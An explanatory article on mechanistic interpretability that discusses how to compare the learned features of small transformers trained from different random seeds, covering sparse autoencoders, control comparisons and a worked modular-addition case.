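# Comparing the learned features of two small transformers trained on the same task

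## What it means for two networks to have learned the same thing

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or other symbols) and usually predicts the next one. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that start out random and change during training. Training the same transformer twice on the same task, changing only the seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run), usually produces two networks that perform about equally well but have weights that look unrelated. Such a pair are twin networks, or twins. Comparing them is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

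Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Their task was to predict the next symbol in a simple four-state Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. All three networks came close to the best accuracy any predictor could reach, yet the cosine similarity between the weights of any two was near zero (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles).

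Each network works with a vector of 64 numbers at every position. Schiffman found a three-dimensional subspace in each network that was enough to do the task. Accuracy held up when he kept only this subspace and fell to chance when he removed it. The subspaces of different networks lay nearly at right angles, at 75 to 90 degrees, but a linear map aligned their contents almost perfectly, with correlations near 0.99. The networks have therefore learned the same thing if matching up to a linear map is enough, but not if they must also use the same subspace.

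Comparing two networks this way is contrastive only in the everyday sense. Contrastive learning is a training method that pulls a network's representations of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart.

### Residual stream, features and dictionaries

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

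$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, using a layer of hidden units called neurons. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and starts at (1, 0). If attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (−1, 1), the stream ends at (0, 3). Layers can only add to the stream, so the MLP had to add −1 to remove the initial 1. This arithmetic does not depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream, so a comparison of two streams has to begin by rotating one onto the other.

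A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the network's activations, the vectors it computes on a given input. The strength of the feature is then the inner product of the direction and the activation. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), the strength is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. They also say that changing a feature should change what the network does, so a good correlation with the input is not enough.

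Cosine similarity compares two directions by dividing their inner product by the product of their lengths. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0) and 0 with (−0.8, 0.6). Its similarity with (3, 4) is 1 because the two vectors differ only in length.

If every feature's direction were perpendicular to all the others, a network with 64 dimensions could hold only 64 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks hold many more, in directions that are not perpendicular. For example, three features fit in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so any two have a cosine of −0.5. When one is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and a network can discard negative readings. When two are active together at that strength, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as features seldom occur together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives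 an example of superposition in an image network that has a clean car detector at one layer and spreads the car feature at the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Single neurons make poor units of comparison because one neuron can respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues point to work in which they arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

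The usual tool for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an activation $x$ becomes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned, and each $d_i$ is a vector of length 1. An entry of the dictionary is a latent, $f_i$ is its activity and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity:

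$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

If $x$ = (3, 4), the biases are zero and λ = 0.1, two latents along the axes with activities 3 and 4 reconstruct $x$ exactly, with a penalty of 0.7. A single latent along (0.6, 0.8) with activity 5 also reconstructs it exactly, but its penalty is 0.5, so the loss is lower for the description with fewer active latents. Reducing that latent's activity to 4.95 lowers the loss further, to 0.4975, because the penalty falls to 0.495 while the error rises to only 0.0025. The penalty thus biases the activities downwards, which Barez and colleagues call shrinkage.

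A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network, such as the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096, both trained on the same transformer.

Explained variance (EV) measures how much of the activations a dictionary captures. It is one minus the ratio of the total squared reconstruction error to the total squared deviation from the mean. For three activations 1, 3 and 5, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 8. Reconstructions of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 leave a squared error of 0.5, so the EV is about 0.94. Reconstructions of 5, 3 and 1 leave a squared error of 32, so the EV is −3, which is worse than the EV of 0 from guessing the mean every time.

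### Five senses of "the same"

Two networks can have the same outputs on the training distribution, the same algorithm, the same features, the same directions or the same weights. These criteria go roughly from loosest to strictest, and a pair of networks can meet one without meeting the next.

Two networks can produce the same outputs using different algorithms. For example, on a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2. One program could store all 144 sums in a table, while another could add the two numbers and subtract 12 whenever the total reaches 12. Their outputs match for every pair in the table, but an input outside it, such as 13 + 5, would distinguish them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports two distinct algorithms, called Clock and Pizza, in transformers that had learned this kind of modular addition. The algorithm varied with the network's width and the strength of its attention,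 so the result shows that the task alone does not determine the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that changing only the random seed can change the algorithm.

Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both clock and pizza transformers as carrying out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders under several divisors, but the two still differ at a lower level. A claim that two networks share an algorithm therefore has to specify the level at which they are being compared.

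Networks that learn the same algorithm can still use different features. Schiffman also trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, and all three learned to add by rotating around a circle. Adding 1 can correspond to a rotation of 1/53 of a circle, 2/53, and so on up to 26/53. Any one of these rotations is enough, but the networks used different sets of several. A feature tied to the 5/53 rotation peaks on different numbers from a feature tied to the 7/53 rotation, so the two are not active on the same inputs.

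Shared features are easiest to see in a pair of one-layer language models that Bricken and colleagues trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. They learned a dictionary for each model, took a latent from the first that responds to Arabic script, and searched the second model's dictionary for the latent whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Over some 41 million tokens, the best match had a correlation of 0.91. This correlation does not measure whether the two latents have similar directions. If one network represented Arabic script along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), the latents could be active on exactly the same tokens even though the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.

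Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, build this distinction into their method. They first pair latents by activity, then use measures that ignore rotation to test whether the paired directions have similar relations to one another. These relations can differ even when the pairing is perfect. For example, three features might be 120 degrees apart in one network but separated by angles of 90, 90 and 180 degrees in the other, and no rotation turns one arrangement into the other.

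Two features can also be active on the same inputs but affect the output differently. Bricken and colleagues compared how each latent raises or lowers the scores of all possible next tokens, and the two Arabic-script latents correlated at only 0.23 on this measure. A second pair, which fires on an abbreviation for a journal in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation of effects. They attribute the gap to superposition. In their account, both latents in a pair raise the scores of the tokens that matter, while their thousands of small effects on other tokens are interference, which differs between networks. In support, they weighted each latent's activity by its effect on the token that actually came next, and found that agreement on this measure broadly followed activation correlation. The explanation is plausible for one-layer models, where a latent's effect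 on the output is nearly linear, but that simplification does not hold in deeper networks.

Two networks with identical directions can still have different weights, because their hidden units can be in a different order. For example, suppose a network computes 3·ReLU(2x) + 1·ReLU(−x) with two hidden units. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (2, −1, 3, 1) to (−1, 2, 1, 3). The function stays the same, but the cosine between the two lists is 0.13. Relabelling hidden units alone would therefore produce roughly the near-zero cosine found between the weights of twins, so Schiffman's result on this point is less striking than it sounds.

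Only identical weights guarantee every other kind of sameness. The rest of the ordering is a rule of thumb, since two networks could have the same features in the same directions at one layer and combine them differently at the next.

### Convergent learning and universality

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random initial weights, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst only about 0.3. They concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also learns some rare features with no counterpart in the others, or at least none in a single unit.

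Five years later Olah and colleagues generalized this into the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" (a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them). They had repeatedly found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in image networks of different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that correlation can mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body will often fire on the same pictures even though they are different features.

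Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the hypothesis that networks converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, the hypothesis that their internal representations converge. They find that recurring features, attention patterns and circuits support the weak form. Support for the strong form comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found to be fragile.

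### What the task forces and what chance decides

Comparing twin networks is meant to separate what the task forces any network to learn from what depends on the random initialization. Schiffman's Markov chain is simple enough to do this partly by hand. It has four symbols, and the next symbol depends only on the current one. Four points, one for each symbol, span at most three dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so a network that keeps only what it needs will end up with a three-dimensional subspace. A linear map can take any four of these centered points that span three dimensions to any other four centered points, so correlations near 0.99 are almost inevitable.

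The orientation of the subspace looks random. Schiffman reports overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, where two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would overlap by 3/64, or about 0.05.

No such calculation is possible for richer tasks, and the choice of measure begins to affect the result. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models trained from different seeds. It reports striking agreement in their large-scale structure, along with differences whose source it does not trace. It also acknowledges a tension between wanting universality and wanting a method that still detects meaningful differences between seeds. The correlations in the Markov example illustrate this tension, because a measure that allows any linear re-mapping cannot detect that the subspaces point in different directions.

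Because twins share their architecture and their data, agreement between them is only weak evidence that a feature would recur in a different kind of network. Bricken and colleagues describe such agreement as "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". Disagreement is more informative, because if one twin has a feature that the other lacks, the task does not force a network to learn it. This holds only if the feature is really missing and the dictionary did not simply fail to find it.

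## Choosing the task and training the pair

A researcher who knows beforehand which features a network should have can more easily tell whether a feature is missing from the network or the dictionary failed to find it. How much a researcher can know in advance varies greatly between tasks, and is greatest for the tasks least like language.

### Four kinds of task

Arithmetic with a known solution gives the most control, because a researcher can list the candidate features (the rotations described above) before training starts. Addition modulo 53 also has only 2,809 possible inputs, so the researcher can run both models on all of them. But all the numbers are about equally common, so a researcher can't use arithmetic to study effects that depend on how rare a feature is. In language, some features occur in every sentence and others once in a million words.

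In bracket matching, a network reads a string such as (()) and determines whether every bracket closes properly. The answer depends on how many brackets are open at each point, which a researcher can compute and then look for in the activations. But knowing the task does not tell the researcher which mechanism the network uses. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that transformers with near-perfect performance on brackets typically lack attention patterns that resemble a stack, the textbook data structure for this problem. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) wrote out an algorithm that needed 15 hidden neurons to handle three kinds of bracket, but the two-layer transformer he trained on the same task used all 256 in each layer.

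When researchers plant the features in synthetic data, they know every feature a dictionary should find. The purest version uses no transformer. The researcher invents a set of directions, adds a few of them together to make each artificial activation, and checks whether a dictionary recovers the directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on the activations. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reached an EV of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted directions and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activity here, so a dictionary can capture most of the variance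 while missing most of the features.

A latent that appears in only one twin's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the networks differ, especially if the feature is rare. The strength of this evidence depends on how many features there are relative to dimensions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recovered 512 planted features in 256 dimensions almost perfectly once they had tuned the sparsity penalty. Korznikov and colleagues used data whose features occur independently, and they expect recovery to be even harder for real features, which often occur together.

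One-layer language models, like the pair that Bricken and colleagues trained, have a realistic mix of common and rare features, but there is no known correct set of features to check the results against. They also can't show what networks build up over several layers. Researchers who want deeper language models don't have to train them, because nine versions of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model from the research group EleutherAI, are public and differ in their seeds. For a first comparison, bracket matching is probably the best compromise, because its intermediate quantities are known but the network can still solve it in more than one way.

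### What to vary and what to hold fixed

One seed often sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Setting them separately takes almost no extra work and lets a researcher tell their effects apart. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 15 networks for each configuration of a bracket classifier, combining five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Of the 105 possible pairs, 15 share their starting weights, 30 share their data order and 60 share neither. If the pairs that share starting weights disagree as much as the pairs that share neither, data order alone can produce the disagreement.

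Agreement between the two networks is harder to interpret. If they start with the same weights, whatever they have in common after training may be left over from the start. Evidence that the task forces networks to learn a feature has to come from networks with different starting weights. Varying the data order as well makes the test stricter.

Everything else should stay fixed, including the make-up of the data, because a slight change in the data can change what a network learns, even on nominally the same task. In the task that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues designed, two rules fit the training set perfectly. Nested accepts only properly nested strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with as many closing as opening brackets. The training set leaves out strings such as `)(`, on which the rules disagree. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained 100 networks on this task, using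 ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Most learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. Wang and Murfet then added properly nested strings followed by two extra closing brackets. Both rules reject these strings, yet all 100 networks trained on the enlarged set learned Equal-Count.

The architecture also affects which rule a network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, but no one-layer network learned Nested. Someone who trained only one-layer networks would have concluded that the task rules out Nested.

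### Freezing the input and output weights

McCann trained two groups of five bracket-matching networks. In one group, he trained the first network normally, copied its input and output weights into the other four, and kept those weights frozen while he trained the remaining weights. (The input weights turn tokens into vectors, and the output weights turn the final vectors into predictions.) The five networks in the other group shared no weights.

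Freezing makes the weights easier to compare, because all the networks then use the same directions at the input and output. After McCann's initial alignment of each pair of networks, the largest mean squared difference between their weights was about 0.5 in the frozen group and about 7.5 in the independent group. But he traced the extra difference in the independent group entirely to the output weights, which freezing makes identical, so the lower figure is not evidence that the layers in between are more alike.

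Freezing also makes some of the activations agree by design. Before the first layer, frozen twins have identical residual streams, so a dictionary trained on one works on the other. The shared output weights also fix the directions that determine each network's answer. McCann found that a direction for bracket depth taken from the first network worked unchanged in the others. Counting such results as convergence would be a mistake. Independent training is the safer default. Freezing is useful for comparing individual weights but adds little when comparing features, since the rotation McCann fits between twins works about as well in the independent group.

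### Checking that the twins behave alike

The two transformers should compute the same function before anyone compares how they compute it. Accuracy is the usual check, but it is also the weakest. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they had trained on. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as Equal-Count does, and another rejected most, as Nested does. A small third cluster classified them by the first symbol alone, although these networks did not use that shortcut on familiar strings.

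The KL divergence is more sensitive than accuracy because it compares all the probabilities that two networks assign, not just their top choices. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible outputs, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both pick the first answer, so their accuracy is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. In the opposite direction it is about 0.31, so both values are worth reporting.

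McCann set a threshold of 0.0001 for the mean divergence before his analysis. In each of his two groups, three of the four pairs he compared fell below it, and the fourth exceeded it by a factor of less than two. A mean can hide rare disagreements, so the largest divergences are also worth checking. If two models agreed perfectly except at one position in 10,000, where the divergence was 0.23, the mean would be only 0.000023 and the pair would pass.

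Inputs outside the training range can distinguish rules that give the same answers within it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) offers a simple design for brackets, which is to train on strings nested at most two deep, then test separately on new arrangements of the same depth and on deeper ones. It is easy to stay inside the training range by accident. McCann's long test strings had 50 to 60 symbols, but his training strings had 2 to 62, so the test covered new strings but no new lengths. The most useful inputs are those for which two plausible rules give different answers. Finding them requires guessing the rules, which is feasible for brackets but much harder for a language model.

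Networks that turn out to follow different rules are still worth keeping, because a researcher can group them by rule and compare networks within and between groups. If a similarity measure gives two networks with different rules as high a score as two with the same rule, it is not detecting the features that distinguish the rules.

### How many networks

Two networks give only one comparison, and they may agree by chance. Suppose that 30 of 100 training runs learn Nested and 70 learn Equal-Count, which is roughly what the average scores in Wang and Murfet's original runs suggest. Two runs picked at random would then follow the same rule about 58% of the time, so a researcher who trained only two might see them agree and conclude that the task determines which rule is learned.

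If all $n$ networks have a feature, the share of training runs that lack it could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the 95% confidence level. This bound falls slowly as networks are added, from 78% for two networks to 45% for five and 26% for ten, and it takes 59 networks to bring it below 5%.

A set of $n$ networks contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five networks give ten. These pairs are not independent, because each network belongs to four of them. If only one of the five networks lacks a feature, four of the ten pairs disagree, and reporting 40% disagreement makes one odd network look like a widespread difference. Error bars should therefore come from leaving out or resampling whole networks. Comparing every network with a single reference, as McCann does in his frozen group, avoids this double counting, but any oddity of the reference then affects every comparison.

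### Control pairs

A similarity score between the two transformers means little without scores from pairs whose similarity is already known. Four such pairs are worth preparing before the main comparison.

| Control pair | What to expect | False conclusion it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A network with itself, using one dictionary | Perfect agreement | The twins differ, when a fault in the code or the measure lowers every score |
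| One network with two dictionaries | High but imperfect agreement | The twins differ, when only their dictionaries do |
| A trained network with an untrained one | Clearly less agreement than between twins | Training produced the shared features, when the inputs and the architecture supply them |
| Twins with their inputs shuffled against each other | Agreement at chance level | The best matches are real, when a search through thousands of latents would find some anyway |

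A stricter version of the self-comparison applies a random rotation to one copy of the activations and its dictionary. A method meant to be independent of the choice of coordinates should still give perfect agreement.

The two dictionaries in the second control need different seeds, as do the twins' dictionaries, because dictionaries that start from the same random directions could match for that reason alone. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their random starting points. In a language model with about two billion parameters, they forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, and EV for one type of SAE fell only from 0.85 to 0.79.

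For the shuffled control, the researcher pairs one twin's activations on each input with the other twin's activations on a different input. Suppose a latent in one twin fires on one of 1,000 tokens, and the other twin has 4,096 latents that each fire on one token chosen at random. There is about a 98% chance that at least one of them fires on the same token, giving a correlation of 1. Such chance matches become rarer with more tokens. Shuffling whole sequences while keeping each token's position also shows how much agreement comes from position alone, for example from latents that fire on the first token of every text.

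### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs a trained network to produce latents that look meaningful. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge which marked tokens in a text activated the latent. The scores for these judgments were similar for random and trained networks in many settings. As a check, they ran the trained models with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to near chance.

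The likely reason is that a random network still receives a consistent vector for each token. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = \sum_i z_i (W d_i)$, which changes the directions but not the activities $z_i$. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

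Heap and colleagues scored descriptions and did not match latents between networks, but the same reasoning applies to twins. Two untrained networks could each have a latent that fires only on the word "papers". The two latents would have a correlation near 1 even though neither network had learned anything. To detect such latents, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, which is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. Comparing twins separately on low-entropy and high-entropy latents would keep word detectors from inflating the agreement.

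The problem may be milder in small networks. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also note that Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer transformers.

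## What differs when the algorithm is known: modular addition

Several groups have worked out how small networks add modulo a prime number, in enough detail to test a comparison method against a known answer. Two transformers trained on this task can run the same algorithm without sharing a single feature. When that happens, matching their features by correlation finds almost nothing in common.

### How a small transformer adds

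Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers and an equals sign. The network has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The networks memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but answered new pairs correctly only after roughly 10,000. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Its timing varied with the seed, so a comparison at a fixed training step could pair a network that has generalised with one that has only memorised.

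The features are waves. For a frequency $k$, the network represents a number $x$ by the pair

$$\cos(w_k x),\ \sin(w_k x), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

which is a point on a circle. Adding 1 to $x$ moves the point $k/113$ of the way round. Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 56 different frequencies.

For each frequency it uses, the network adds $a$ and $b$ as follows:

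1. The embedding (the input weights) turns the two numbers into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into waves of the sum. With $u=w_k a$ and $v=w_k b$, they use the identity $\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v$ and its counterpart for the sine.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer.
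4. The scores from all the frequencies add up, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than the best wrong answer. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52.

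Nanda and colleagues focused on a network that used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Waves of the form in step 3 at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The embedding also contained a sixth frequency that the later layers barely used, so a comparison of embeddings alone would count a feature that has little effect on the answer.

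Step 2 requires multiplication, while a layer's weights can only add. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads do some of the multiplying, which is possible because attention multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. The MLP can also multiply, because its activation function is not a straight line. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out the theory for two-layer networks without attention, using the square in place of ReLU. Suppose a neuron receives $\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)$, where the phase $\varphi$ determines where the wave peaks. Squaring this gives

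$$1+\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a-b))+\tfrac12\cos(2wa+2\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos(2wb+2\varphi).$$

The second term is the wave of the sum, at twice the original phase. In trained ReLU networks, He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights form a wave with exactly this doubled phase, $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. They also found that the phases of neurons with the same frequency spread almost evenly around the circle. Multiplying the squared signal by the output weights and averaging over all phases leaves

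$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

For 3 + 5, summing over all the frequencies gives a peak at 8 and peaks half as high at 6 and 10. The result is noisy, but the highest peak is still at the correct answer.

### Different seeds, different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and different seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but their frequencies were mostly different. Removing a network's main frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with ln 113, or about 4.7, for uniform guessing.

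| Network | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Original run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Seven of the ten possible pairs share no frequency, and the other three share one each. This is close to what random draws would produce. If each network drew its frequencies uniformly from the 56, about 7.4 of the ten pairs would share none. For two networks with five frequencies each, the chance of no overlap would be

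$$\frac{51}{56}\cdot\frac{50}{55}\cdot\frac{49}{54}\cdot\frac{48}{53}\cdot\frac{47}{52}\approx 0.61.$$

Five networks are too few to rule out a mild preference for some frequencies, but a symmetry argument rules it out when the modulus is prime. Doubling every number turns 3 + 5 = 8 into 6 + 10 = 16, which is also correct, so doubling renames the numbers without changing the task. It also turns each frequency into another, and multiplying by a suitable number can turn any frequency into any other. Random starting weights are drawn the same way for every number, so every frequency has the same chance of appearing in the trained network. The argument does not cover combinations of frequencies, and some may work better together than others, so 0.61 is only an approximation.

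The symmetry between frequencies fails when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, and no renaming of the numbers can turn it into a wave of frequency 1, which repeats only after 66. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained modulo 66 learn frequencies that repeat early more often than others. Two networks trained on such a modulus would therefore tend to share more frequencies than uniform draws predict.

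He and colleagues explain how a neuron's starting weights determine which frequency it learns. At the start of training, each neuron's weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. In their simplified model, the frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between input and output phases grows fastest and eventually dominates the neuron. They proved this for squared activations and small starting weights, and their experiments with ReLU networks also ended with one frequency per neuron.

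Yet in those experiments the twins would have had the same set of frequencies. The networks added modulo 23, where there are only 11 frequencies, and their 512 neurons covered all 11, so only the assignment of frequencies to neurons was left to chance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learned every available frequency. Adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, and that number grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

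The same paper proves a theorem that helps explain why so few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network draws its frequencies at random and weights them equally. For a modulus of 113, the theorem implies that four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Many different sets of frequencies can therefore solve the task, so a network need not learn any particular set.

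### Why matching by correlation finds nothing

Suppose one twin has the feature $\cos(w_k x)$ and the other has $\cos(w_l x)$, with different frequencies $k$ and $l$ between 1 and 56. Their product is

$$\cos(w_k x)\cos(w_l x)=\tfrac12\cos(w_{k-l}\,x)+\tfrac12\cos(w_{k+l}\,x).$$

Over all 113 values of $x$, each wave on the right runs through evenly spaced points on a circle, so its values add up to zero. The two original waves also have a mean of zero. Their correlation is therefore exactly zero.

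The case of $p = 5$ is small enough to check by hand. Frequency 1 gives the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the numbers 0 to 4, and frequency 2 gives 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81. Multiplying the two lists term by term gives 1 and four values of −0.25, which add up to zero. The result also holds for waves of the sum $a+b$, because every sum occurs equally often among all pairs $(a, b)$.

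The two features can be related even if their correlation is zero. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the value of a wave determines the value of the wave with twice its frequency. This relationship is quadratic, and correlation detects only linear relationships.

The correlation between waves of different frequencies is exactly zero only for complete waves. Dictionary latents cannot go below zero, so a single latent can capture at most the positive half of a wave. Two half-waves correlate at about 0.33 if one has twice the frequency of the other and their peaks line up. For other pairs of frequencies, the absolute correlation is below 0.1. The original run and seed 1 have no frequency in common, but they contain two doubled pairs. Doubling 41 gives 82, which is the same frequency as 31 (113 − 82), and doubling 52 gives 104, which is the same as 9. The best matches between dictionaries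 that had recovered these half-waves would therefore have correlations of about 0.33. Most researchers would correctly take that as a sign that the features differ, even though the two runs use the same algorithm.

Renaming the inputs can reveal the connection. In the example with $p = 5$, the frequency-2 values taken in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, which are exactly the values of frequency 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* uses this kind of renaming to compare neurons with different frequencies, and after renaming their activity looks much the same. The method is legitimate because these renamings preserve addition. If researchers could put the inputs in any order, many unrelated features would match too. When a task's structure is unknown, researchers usually can't tell which renamings to allow.

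### Features that are planes

Two networks can share a frequency and still have poorly matched features. If two waves have the same frequency and a phase difference of $\varphi$, their product is

$$\cos(u)\cos(u+\varphi)=\tfrac12\cos\varphi+\tfrac12\cos(2u+\varphi).$$

The last term again averages to zero. Each wave has a variance of ½, so the correlation is $\cos\varphi$. It is 0.71 for a phase difference of 45 degrees and zero for 90 degrees.

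The original run and seed 3 both use frequency 52, for example. If a researcher took a single wave of that frequency from each network, the correlation could be anything from −1 to 1. But each network has both a cosine and a sine at this frequency, and together they span a plane. Every phase corresponds to some direction in that plane, as in

$$\cos(u-45^\circ)=0.71\cos u+0.71\sin u.$$

Up to sign, a shifted wave's correlations with the cosine and the sine are $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. The squares of these correlations add up to 1, so a linear combination of the cosine and sine predicts the shifted wave perfectly. The plane they span is therefore a better unit of comparison than any single direction in it. To compare two planes, a researcher can predict each wave in one twin from the pair of waves in the other. The explained variance is 1 if the frequencies match and 0 if they differ,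 whatever the phases.

The results of matching one direction at a time also depend on how many directions cover the plane. With four evenly spaced phases, a wave from the other twin can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest one, so its best correlation could be as low as 0.71. Nanda and colleagues found 44 neurons devoted to frequency 14. If their phases were evenly spaced, every phase would be within about 4 degrees of one of them, and the best correlation would always exceed 0.99. A larger dictionary could therefore make two networks look more alike just by covering the same plane more densely.

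### Clock and Pizza

Two networks that use the same frequencies could still compute the answer differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* compares a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights are constant, both trained to add modulo 59. The paper attributes the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, to the standard transformer. This algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers to get a new point on the circle. The paper attributes the Pizza algorithm to the transformer with constant attention. This algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which lies inside the circle.

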